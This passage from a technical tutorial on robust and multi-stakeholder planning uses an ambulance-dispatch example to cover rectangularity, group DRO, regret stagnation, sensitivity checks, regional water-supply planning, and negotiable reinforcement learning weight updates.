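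### Two policies instead of one

KAPS can also prepare several policies and decide which environments should share one, provided the organisation will know its environment before it starts. In tests with anything from one policy to one per environment, adding the second policy brought the largest improvement. In the frozen-lake and power-management problems, two policies removed all the regret. In the maintenance family, KAPS found the best pair in about 100 seconds or less, even with 501 states or 100 environments.

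For the ambulance service, the best single policy has a largest regret of 16. This falls to 10 with policies A and B, or with A and C, and to zero with all three. The third policy brings the larger gain here, so the pattern in the benchmarks does not always hold. Either pair still does better than the random mixture, whose largest regret is 12.1, and does not leave any patient's service to chance. Paying for better storm warnings may therefore be worth more than improving the optimisation.

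### Mixing environments within one run

Much of robust planning avoids the computational difficulty by making an assumption called rectangularity. It lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately in each state and for each action, without sticking to one environment throughout. The planner can then work backwards from the end, one state at a time:

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

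Here V(s) is the total reward the planner can guarantee from state s, and $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of transition probabilities considered possible for action a in that state. The reward for moving to state s′ is r(s, a, s′), and γ discounts later rewards. For many common sets, each minimum is easy to compute. The 3-SAT puzzle was hard because one set of choices had to fit several complete environments, but this formula doesn't involve complete environments.

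The drawback of rectangularity is that the planner prepares for combinations that cannot occur. Suppose an ambulance reaches a patient in time only if the dispatcher can contact a crew and the crew can then get through. In a storm, the radio always works and 70 percent of crews get through. In a power failure, the radio works for 60 percent of calls and every crew gets through. The success rate is therefore at least 60 percent in either environment. Under rectangularity, the adversary can combine the radio failures of the power failure with the road conditions of the storm, which lowers the rate to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent. A rival policy that reaches 50 percent in both environments would then look better, although it is worse in both.

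Rectangularity is reasonable when conditions vary independently, for instance if the radio can fail during a storm. When they don't, the service should keep whole environments on its list and accept a slower or approximate search. It can still use the rectangular calculation as a quick check, because a policy's real worst-case value is never lower than the rectangular one.

### When the worst group has few examples

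The adversary puts the most weight on the environments with the lowest estimated performance, and in practice these are often the ones with the least data. Suppose policy C reaches 60 percent of calls in all three environments, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the three estimates will then average about 56 percent, so the worst case will look about 4 points worse than it is on average, and chance will determine which environment gets the most weight.

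Mohri and colleagues measure how much a set of weights magnifies the problem. If environment e has n(e) recorded calls and weight q(e), their formula implies an effective sample size of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_e q(e)^2/n(e)}.$$

Suppose the service has records of 10,000 calls: 9,600 from normal days, 300 from storms and 100 from power failures. The effective sample is the full 10,000 if the weights match these shares, but only about 300 under the least favourable distribution, because power failures have 58 percent of the weight and 1 percent of the data. The guarantees are especially weak when every phone is its own group. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the guarantees depend on the client with the least data, and a typical phone has only a few hundred examples. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients and adding a penalty that keeps the weights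 closer to the data shares.

Sagawa and colleagues ran into a different problem with small groups. They tested group DRO on three benchmarks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer:

- **Waterbirds:** The model must tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appear against water. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a water bird on land.
- **CelebA:** The model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 examples.
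- **MultiNLI:** The model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 of 206,175 examples contain such a word where the second sentence does follow.

At first, group DRO barely helped on two of the three datasets. On CelebA, both ordinary training and group DRO classified about 95 percent of all test pictures correctly but only 41.1 percent in the worst group. The networks had memorised the training data, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the adversary had no high-loss group to give more weight to. Penalising large parameters or ending training early kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, and group DRO then worked.

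The next table gives the percentage of correct answers in the worst group, with the overall average in brackets. "Equal group weights" means training draws equally often from every group, with no adversary.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (97.0) | 88.0 (95.1) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (94.9) | 83.3 (92.9) | 88.9 (92.9) |
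| MultiNLI | 66.4 (82.8) | 64.8 (81.2) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Group DRO lowered the average by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised the worst group's result by 11 to 41 points. On the two image benchmarks, most of the improvement came from equal weights, which are much simpler. On the text benchmark, equal weights did slightly worse than ordinary training, and only the adversary helped. These experiments used networks from the 2010s and groups that the researchers defined in advance around a known weakness. In the more recent language-model test in the previous section, group weights alone improved little.

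To protect small groups further, Sagawa and colleagues added a constant divided by the square root of the group's size to each group's loss. This raises the loss most for small groups, so they get more weight in training. In one setting on Waterbirds, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered the average from 96.6 to 93.7. The penalty proposed by Mohri and colleagues instead takes weight away from small groups. The first method addresses the risk that a model memorises 56 pictures and fails on the next one, while the second keeps a performance estimate from 100 calls, which may be wrong, from determining the whole policy. An ambulance service that compares finished policies faces mainly the second risk, and the best solution is to collect more data on power failures, by simulation or in drills.

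### Environments that drop out of training

Minimax regret has another weakness when a program learns by practice. Once the largest regret can't fall further, the adversary gains nothing by selecting other environments, even if the policy could still improve in them. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls this regret stagnation.

One example combines ordinary mazes with two T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is at the left or right end, and the agent cannot see which. It gains 1 for the correct end and loses 1 for the wrong one, so it can do no better than guess, for an expected reward of 0 and a regret of 1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal is worth 0.9, so the regret is never more than 0.9. The adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time, although the agent has nothing left to learn there, and never choosing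 the ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve.

The same can happen with dispatch policies. A version of B that reaches 60 percent of calls in a storm instead of 70 has regrets of 16, 10 and 10, so its largest regret is the same as B's. Minimax regret ranks the two policies equally, although the new version is worse in a storm and no better in any other environment.

Beukman and colleagues solve the problem in stages. They first find a minimax-regret policy, then fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the adversary selected. Next they minimise the largest regret in the remaining environments by changing only what the policy does in other situations. They repeat this until they have covered every environment. The original guarantee still holds, and no stage can raise the largest regret among the remaining environments. In their experiments, ReMiDi,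 an algorithm based on this idea, kept improving after standard training had stalled. It can't help where a remaining environment looks exactly like an earlier one, because the policy must then behave the same way in both.

The minimum weight of 0.1 is a simpler precaution that guarantees training keeps returning to every environment. However, it slightly raises the largest regret, an increase that the staged method avoids.

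### A test on simulated robots

Some criteria do not need an adversary that learns. For rank weights, sorting a policy's results from worst to best gives the worst distribution directly. You et al. use this in their training method, which divides the range of possible conditions into blocks, tests the current policy at one point in each block, sorts the results, assigns the weights and then improves the policy. A second version works without knowing how likely the conditions are. The first version takes a lot of computation when many conditions vary at once. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of blocks when one condition varies, but multiplies it by 32 when five do.

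Both versions were tested on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The conditions varied in the robot's density and the ground's friction in five of the tasks, and in body size and length in the sixth. Each method was trained with six random seeds and tested under 100 conditions per task. The table shows the scores with caution k = 1 next to those of the best of four existing methods.

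| Task | Best existing method | Probabilities known | Probabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 12.57 | 14.38 | 13.63 |
| Hopper | 1,578 | 1,942 | 1,772 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,665 | 3,067 | 2,760 |
| Humanoid | 89.5 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Ant | 2,307 | 3,212 | 3,213 |
| Walker 2d | 1,368 | 1,373 | 1,268 |

The version with known probabilities had a higher average score than the existing methods on every task, but its lead on Walker 2d was 5 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was 567. You et al. write that the other version also beats the existing methods, but it scored 100 points below the best of them on Walker 2d. The clearest gain was on Ant.

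It is less clear that the weights caused the gains. At k = 0 the new method optimises the plain average, as one existing method does, yet it scored 3,393 on Ant against that method's 2,475. Part of its advantage therefore probably comes from how it samples and evaluates the conditions. On the worst tenth of results, which k = 21 approximates, the new method led on five tasks and trailed slightly on Half Cheetah (2,497 against 2,523). The experiment shows that a policy can be trained for a chosen degree of caution without an obvious loss elsewhere, at least when only two conditions vary.

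## Checking the result and revising it after deployment

The computed policy is the best one for a particular set of weights, environments, people and formulas, most of which the ambulance service could reasonably have chosen differently. Before adopting the policy, the service should find out which of these choices affect the result. After deployment, daily records will show whose forecasts were good, and the service needs a rule for responding to those records.

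### Five checks before adoption

The checks start with the numbers that are easiest to change and end with the list of policies itself.

| Check | Failure it detects | How the failure shows | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Vary each stakeholder's weights | The choice depends on more precision than anyone has | A small change in one weight selects another policy | The interviews |
| 2. Merge and split environments | The length of the list is acting as a hidden weight | The choice changes although nobody has learned anything | The list and its categories |
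| 3. Remove one stakeholder at a time | One person decides alone | Only that person's removal ever changes the choice | The combination rule |
| 4. Rescore under other criteria | The formula matters more than the priorities | Criteria that fit the same answers select different policies | The choice of criterion |
| 5. Look for a policy that every stakeholder prefers | The objective violates the Pareto principle, or the search missed a good policy | Everyone's own score ranks another policy higher | The combination rule or the search |

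The service first checks the result by changing one weight at a time, rescaling the others, and recording where another policy takes the lead. Under the averaged contamination scores with ε = 0.3, B led C by only 0.36 points, and C won once the third stakeholder moved a tenth of the weight away from normal days. The stakeholder was lying in that earlier example, but an honest person could easily be off by as much, so the service should describe B and C as nearly tied.

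The equal-weight average fails the second check because splitting the normal day in two changed the choice from B to A, as did merging the storm and the power failure. Once weights are assigned to categories, if splitting an environment still changes the choice, the program has divided the weights incorrectly.

The third check needs a new calculation with the same contamination scores. If the service averages the scores, leaving out either the first or the second stakeholder changes the choice from B to C, while leaving out the third has no effect. The first stakeholder therefore has some influence, even though their favourite, A, doesn't win. If the service instead judges each policy by its lowest score, it chooses C, and only leaving out the third stakeholder changes that. The service may want this if the third stakeholder's low score reflects need, but it should know that this stakeholder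 alone determines the choice.

The fourth check also reveals a problem. One stakeholder's answer about caution was consistent with three criteria that did not all select the same policy, so the interviewer needs to ask the second question, about rarer bad days.

Under plain averages, A, B and C all pass the fifth check, because each is some stakeholder's clear favourite. The intersection of the ambiguity sets at ε = 0.6 fails it, because it selected B although all three stakeholders scored C higher. When the check turns up a policy that everyone prefers, the service still has to rule out spurious unanimity before switching to it.

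### Shared water plans in North Carolina

Raleigh, Durham, Cary and Chapel Hill, in North Carolina's Research Triangle, run separate water utilities that can transfer water to one another in a drought. Researchers have tested shared plans for the region in several ways that resemble these checks.

The slides for *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) describe the design. Each utility has four settings: the risk of failure at which it restricts water use, the risk at which it requests transfers, the share of revenue it saves for droughts, and the share it spends on insurance, so a plan for four utilities is a list of 16 numbers. The search looks for plans with high reliability, infrequent restrictions, low average losses and low losses in the worst 1 percent of cases. A plan's score on each objective is the score of the utility that does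 worst. The utilities wanted reliability above 99 percent, restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years and a worst-case cost below 5 percent. No plan that relied on restrictions alone, which was the existing practice, met these requirements.

In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman and colleagues (2015) analyzed this case using different ways of generating plans, sampling possible futures, measuring robustness, and identifying the uncertainties that matter. These choices led to substantially different plans. According to Reed and Herman, only one of the robustness measures, multivariate satisficing, selected a plan that met the utilities' requirements. It counts the futures in which a plan meets all the requirements together.

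The success of this measure is partly built in, since it rewards plans for meeting the same requirements that the researchers then used to judge them. It is more informative that the other measures did not select such a plan, although one was available. A weakness of satisficing is that it depends heavily on the threshold. If the ambulance service counted the environments in which crews reach at least 60 percent of calls, C would win with three out of three. At 65 percent, C would meet the target in none of them and B would win with two. A simple count also treats narrowly missing the target the same as missing it disastrously.

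Searching for plans by computer produced more robust ones than starting from a prepared list, which can favour the status quo. Growth in demand affected a plan's success more than river flow did, so a planner who listed environments that differed only in rainfall would have missed the main threat. Adjusting the weights later could not have corrected this.

The utilities' interests can also conflict. *Advancing Regional Water Supply Portfolio Management and Cooperative Infrastructure Investment Pathways* (Trindade, 2019) describes earlier work on the region in which making one utility as robust as possible could badly weaken the others. Trindade changed the search to test each candidate plan against varying demand growth and other poorly known conditions from the beginning, instead of adding them afterwards. The resulting plans were substantially more robust for the individual utilities and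 for the region, and coordinated limits on demand reduced the conflicts. Some of the disagreement had evidently come from searching too narrow a range of futures, a cause worth ruling out before asking anyone to accept a lower weight.

*Advancing Regional Water Supply Management and Infrastructure Investment Pathways*, a later study by Gold, Reed and colleagues, extends the partnership to six utilities. It compares several definitions of robustness, each with different priorities among the objectives, and finds that commonly used ones can unintentionally do serious harm to equity between the partners. Such comparisons take a lot of computing. *Cooperation rewards water utilities* (2022), a report from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, describes tests of the region's system, which serves about two million residents, over millions of possible futures up to 2060.

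The third check is a practical matter for water utilities, because a partner can actually leave. *Navigating Regional Robustness Conflicts By Discovering Cooperative Safe Operating Spaces* warns that a regional plan may be vulnerable if even one utility doesn't follow it. Gold, Reed and colleagues, in *Power and Pathways*, used optimisation to find how partners might gain by abandoning a robust plan. *Evaluating Implementation Uncertainties and Defining Safe Operating Spaces* maps how far partners can depart from an agreement before its robustness deteriorates. Both used the Sedento Valley, a fictional region built for testing, so they demonstrate a method rather than predict what real utilities will do. Gorelick, Gold and colleagues, in *Impact of inter-utility agreements on cooperative regional water infrastructure investment*, point out that even an agreement every partner keeps can create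 supply and financial risks if demand grows differently from the forecast.

Researchers have since applied the method in Brazil's Federal District, where one utility serves a poorer area of about 465,000 households and a richer one of about 200,000. *Exploring Equity Challenges within Deeply Uncertain Water Supply Investment Pathways* (2024) describes a two-stage test that the ambulance service could copy. The researchers searched for plans using one set of futures, then rescored them on a much broader and harder set with several robustness measures. This detects plans that do well only in the conditions used to design them.

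To protect the worse-off area, the Brazilian study scores each objective using the worse of the two areas' results. If one area has lower reliability and the other has higher cost, the combined scores match neither area. The service should therefore also look at each area's results across all objectives, as the study does when it compares the two areas' vulnerability. It found that poorer residents would remain significantly more exposed without urgent investment.

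### Giving more weight to better forecasters

Once a policy is deployed, the stakeholders' forecasts can be compared with what happens. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that the accuracy of these forecasts can affect how much weight each stakeholder should get. He considers two parties with different interests and beliefs who jointly set up a machine to act for them. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

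If the machine can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated using that party's own beliefs. This avoids the dictator of the earlier impossibility theorems because the sum doesn't need a single set of probabilities for everyone.

To see what happens when information arrives, let $\lambda_i$ be stakeholder i's initial weight and $p_i(o)$ the probability that i gave to an observation o, such as a storm on the first day. We can split each expectation according to what the service observes:

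$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i]=\sum_o\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\,p_i(o)\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i\mid o]\Big)$$

What the policy does after a storm affects only the storm's term, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately. Inside the bracket, stakeholder i's expected utility has the weight $\lambda_i p_i(o)$. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the rule:

$$\lambda_i(o)=\frac{\lambda_i\,p_i(o)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,p_j(o)}$$

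The rule multiplies each stakeholder's initial weight by the probability that stakeholder gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the three ambulance stakeholders start with equal weights, and their environment weights are forecasts. They gave a storm probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9, so one storm changes the stakeholder weights to (1/9, 7/9, 1/9). The last column of the table assumes plain averages and unchanged forecasts for later days.

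| First day | First stakeholder | Second stakeholder | Third stakeholder | Best policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | A |
| Storm | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 | B |
| Power failure | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | C |

Since all three stakeholders use the same performance measure, this is the ordinary Bayesian calculation of which forecast is correct. When their interests differ, the same calculation also changes how much each stakeholder's interests count. If the coastal district gives a storm a probability of 0.8 and the inland district gives it 0.2, a storm raises the coast's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The machine then gives more priority to coastal patients because the coast made a better forecast.

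Both districts would agree to this rule in advance. The coast expects its weight to be 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, an average of 0.68. The inland district expects the same average for itself, since it thinks a power failure is more likely. These expected weights add up to 1.36, but the actual weights must add up to 1. The rule is like a bet on whose interests will count, and it is open to the same objection as the mutual-aid plan.

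Critch also assumes the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He calls this assumption critical, because people in a real negotiation should change their minds as they learn what others think. The ambulance service should therefore let its stakeholders exchange evidence before it applies the rule to any remaining disagreement. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the theory further and built a simple agent that follows it. They studied the agent in a simple environment, so their work gives little evidence about whether people would accept the result in public planning.

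### When the weights express importance

The rule makes no sense for weights that express importance. Suppose the third stakeholder's weight of 0.8 on a power failure reflects the electric ventilator at home. If the service treated this weight as a forecast, ten normal days in a row would reduce it to about one in a billion, even though those days are no evidence that the ventilator matters less.

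If a weight combines probability and importance, only the probability should enter the rule. For example, the first stakeholder's weight of 0.1 on a storm might come from a probability of 2 percent and sixfold importance. Their product is 0.12, which becomes 0.1 when the three weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In that case, the correct multiplier after a storm is 0.02.

Even for genuine forecasts, a public service may reject the rule, because residents' claim to an ambulance doesn't depend on how well they forecast the weather. Under the rule, a stakeholder who gave an environment zero probability also loses all influence the first time it occurs. This discourages exaggerated forecasts, but it punishes an honest mistake just as severely. When a storm lasts a week, the service has to use the probability that each stakeholder gave to the whole week, because the seven days are not independent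 tests.

The service can instead keep the stakeholder weights fixed and use the records to correct a shared forecast. It then gives up some plans that every stakeholder would have preferred at the start, such as the bet between the districts. That seems a small loss when the bet puts patients' care at risk. If the service still wants to reward good forecasts, it can guarantee each stakeholder a minimum weight and let the rule divide only the remaining weight.

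### Updating several forecasts

A single stakeholder can also use records to judge which of several forecasts to trust. The usual method updates each distribution in an ambiguity set separately, but the stakeholder may then learn nothing about which one to trust. Halpern and Leung show this with their delivery robot, which doesn't know whether one or ten of its 1,000 cupcakes are broken. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact. After the update, the two forecasts still predict one and ten broken cupcakes, now all among the remaining 900. Both stay in the set with equal standing, even if the first 990 cupcakes turn out to be intact.

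Likelihood updating also changes each forecast's credibility weight. If the service observes event E, the new weight of forecast p is

$$c_p(E)=\frac{c_p\,p(E)}{\max_{p'}\,c_{p'}\,p'(E)}.$$

Dividing by the largest product keeps the most credible forecast's weight at 1. If two forecasts become identical after the update, the higher weight applies. The probability that the first 100 cupcakes are intact is 0.9 under the first forecast (one broken) and about 0.35 under the second (ten broken), so the second forecast's weight falls from 1 to about 0.39. This reduces the largest weighted regret for carrying on from 10,000 to about 3,850. The figure for checking is still 4,999, so the robot should now carry on.

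The first ambulance stakeholder gave the usual forecast weight 1 and the stormy forecast weight 0.5, and chose A. The forecasts give a storm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. After one storm, multiplying each weight by its forecast's storm probability gives 0.1 and 0.3. Dividing both by the larger product gives new weights of 1/3 and 1, and B becomes the best policy. If a normal day follows, the weights become 1 and 0.75, and A is best again.

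A service can't retrain its crews after every change in the weather, so it should collect observations over a longer period and review the policy on fixed dates. Halpern and Leung prove that the order in which observations arrive doesn't affect the final weights, so this loses no information. In Trindade's plans for the Research Triangle, utilities make operating decisions weekly and decide on new infrastructure once a year, using current estimates of the risk of failure. Trindade also mentions that plans covering decades assume people's goals will stay the same, a problem such rules don't solve. A review should therefore include new interviews as well as new data.

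Likelihood updating is appropriate only if the process behind the observations is stable. If the power company replaces its network, old blackout records are of little use for predicting future blackouts. Under stable conditions, the forecasts closest to the truth almost certainly end up with all the credibility, and the rule approaches ordinary expected performance. It is reasonable for caution that comes from a lack of data to fade in this way. But a stakeholder who simply dislikes bad days will still dislike them after ten years of records, so the service should not reduce this caution as evidence accumulates.

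### Plans that reverse when news arrives

A robust criterion can be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it ranks one plan best in advance and another best once information arrives, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose dispatchers learn each morning whether the day will be normal or disrupted, but not whether a storm or a power failure will cause the disruption. The service is confident that a power failure has probability 0.1, and thinks a storm's probability is between 0.05 and 0.7. It plans to use A on normal days and must choose between B and C for disrupted ones. It judges plans by distributionally robust optimisation and updates every distribution in the set separately.

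| Plan | Worst case before the news | Worst case after news of a disruption |
|---|---|---|
| A on normal days, B in a disruption | 72 | 56.7 |
| A on normal days, C in a disruption | 66 | 60 |

In advance, the worst distribution for both plans has many storms, because storms replace normal days, on which A does very well. B is good in storms, so the service plans to use B. Once the service knows that the day is disrupted, the number of normal days no longer matters. The worst distribution for B is now the one with few storms, under which the disruption is a power failure with probability 2/3. The service therefore abandons its plan and uses C.

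If the plans are ranked by a weighted average with one fixed forecast, the ranking can't reverse in this way. The plans differ only on disrupted days, so the one with the higher average beforehand must also have the higher average on those days.

Halpern and Leung's rule avoids this particular reversal. Updating a forecast on the news of a disruption divides its probabilities by the probability it gave to a disruption. The rule multiplies the forecast's credibility weight by the same number, so the two cancel. Apart from a factor common to both plans, each plan's score after the news is its largest expected regret from disrupted days alone. Neither plan has any regret on normal days, so the rule chooses B both before and after the news. But if the service also had to use B on normal days, it would plan to use C in a disruption, since the largest expected regret would be 14.1 with C and 14.6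 with B, and then switch to B when the news came.

One solution is to choose the whole plan in advance and follow it, even if another option scores better on the criterion on the day. This keeps the guarantee the stakeholders negotiated, but dispatchers may find it hard to defend using B when C has the better worst case that morning.

The service can also make the ambiguity set rectangular, so that the adversary chooses how often disruptions occur and, separately, what share of them are storms. Judged in advance, the worst cases are then 63.3 for the plan with B and 66 for the plan with C, so the service plans to use C and has no reason to change later. But the larger set includes a distribution in which more than half of days bring a power failure, and the service was confident that only one in ten does. If most of what the service gives up for this guarantee comes from cases like that,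 it is better to commit to the original plan and set a date for reviewing it.
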